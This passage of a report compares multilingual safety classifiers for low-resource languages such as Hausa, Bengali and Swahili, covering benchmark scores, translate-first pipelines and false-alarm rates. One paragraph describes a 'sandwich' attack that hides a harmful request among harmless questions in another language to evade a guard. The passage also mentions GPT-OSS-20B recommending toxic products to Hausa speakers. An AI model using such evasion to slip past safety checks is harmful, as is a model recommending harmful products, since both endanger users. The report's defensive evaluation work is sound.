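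GRPO raised the average F1 on RTP-LX from 84.1 to 89.3. The final guard scored 91.0 in the trained languages and 86.9 in French, Hindi and Swahili, which were held out. On MultiJail, it scored 97.4 in the trained languages and 96.2 in Swahili, Italian and Korean. Yang and colleagues show the scores for individual languages only in charts, but the 96.2 average implies that the guard caught more than three quarters of the harmful Swahili prompts, even if it made no mistakes in Italian and Korean.

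That is encouraging for a language the guard had never trained on, but MultiJail contains only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100. The RTP-LX result is more informative because that set also includes prompts that count as safe.

MrGuard also performed well when prompts mixed languages. In a "sandwich" attack, the harmful request appears among harmless questions in another language, here Vietnamese. The attack cut Llama Guard 3's average F1 on MultiJail from 77.1 to 8.7, but cut MrGuard's only from 96.5 to 92.4.

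Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) needed much less data in *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment*. Their guard, ConsistentGuard, is based on Qwen2.5-3B and uses only 1,000 English examples. They first trained it on a larger model's reasoning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then used reinforcement learning (GRPO). Finally, they translated the examples into French, Chinese, Japanese, Bengali and Hindi. Where the guard judged a request correctly in one language but not in another, they trained it to prefer the correct reasoning. The loss was similar to DPO, with a penalty for changing the guard's behaviour on the correct example. They describe these stages without mentioning an adapter, so the result isn't evidence about LoRA.

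Bengali was the weakest language on both tests, even though it was in the training data. The guard scored 72.1 in Bengali and 78.9 in English on one test, and 73.6 and 84.3 on the other. The final stage was meant to close such gaps, but it raised the Bengali scores by less than one point.

Chen and colleagues think Qwen's pre-training is weaker in Bengali and Hindi than Llama's, but their comparison of guards based on the two families gives only mixed support for this. On the first test, the Llama-based GuardReasoner scored 4.4 points lower in Bengali than in English, and the Qwen-based ConsistentGuard scored 6.8 points lower. On the second test, both scored between 10 and 11 points lower.

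Two sizes of Llama Guard 3 offer a somewhat better comparison. On the first test, the 1-billion-parameter version scored 10.3 points lower in Bengali than in English, and the 8-billion version scored 5.1 points lower. The smaller version also had the larger drop on the second test, but by a smaller margin. Its base model is presumably worse at Bengali, and a guard can't recognise harm in a sentence that its base model can't interpret.

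### Translating into English first

A team can translate each Hausa request into English and use an English guard, so that safety doesn't depend on how well the guard handles Hausa. Lemofouet and colleagues report that Bell and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with multilingual classifiers for detecting toxic text, and that translating first did better in most low-resource languages.

The scores above suggest why the benefit of translation depends on the language. CultureGuard scored 86.5 on its own English test prompts and 84.1 on the Thai ones, so even perfect translation from Thai could gain only about 2 points. IndicGuard's scores for English and Konkani are 14 points apart, which leaves much more room for improvement.

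However, this approach depends on how well the translation system handles the language. It can still be worthwhile, because translation systems are trained specifically on matched sentences, and a team can choose one that handles Hausa better than its guard does. But languages with little text tend to have poor translation too. The failures are also harder to notice, because if the system omits or softens the harmful phrase, the guard receives a fluent and harmless English sentence.

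Even an accurate translation can lose local meaning. Joshi and colleagues cite, for example, a request for another "Sardar joke", a type of joke that mocks Sikhs. The words translate easily, but an English guard that hasn't learned the term may not flag the request. Slang is also a problem. To build training data for MrGuard, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write prompts full of local expressions that are hard to translate into English. A guard that processes the original text at least has a chance of learning such expressions.

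Translation also delays every message, because the translation model has to finish before the guard can start. If the guard also checks answers, the application has to translate those, and can't safely show the user an answer while the chat model is still writing it. Using both a Hausa guard and an English guard, and blocking whatever either one flags, would miss fewer harmful requests but block more harmless ones.

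### What a guard leaves unchanged

F1 scores understate how much false alarms matter in use, because most real requests are harmless. Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On a test with equal numbers of both, its F1 would be about 92. If only 100 of 10,000 real requests are harmful, it blocks 90 of those and 495 harmless ones, so about five in six blocked requests are harmless. A team would therefore need to measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary Hausa requests, but none of the teams that trained the four guards with adapters did so.

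A guard also doesn't improve the chat model's answers, so a model that writes poor Hausa or refuses harmless questions will keep doing so. Someone who asks about suicide may be blocked when they need a careful reply in their own language. Anyone who can download the chat model can also run it without the guard.

Safety classifiers may also miss harms like the toxic products that GPT-OSS-20B recommended to Hausa speakers. Asking for a product recommendation is harmless, so there is no reason for a guard that checks only requests to block it. A guard that checks answers could stop the recommendation, but only if it can identify the product as toxic. That requires information about the product, which neither understanding Hausa nor translating the answer into English would supply.
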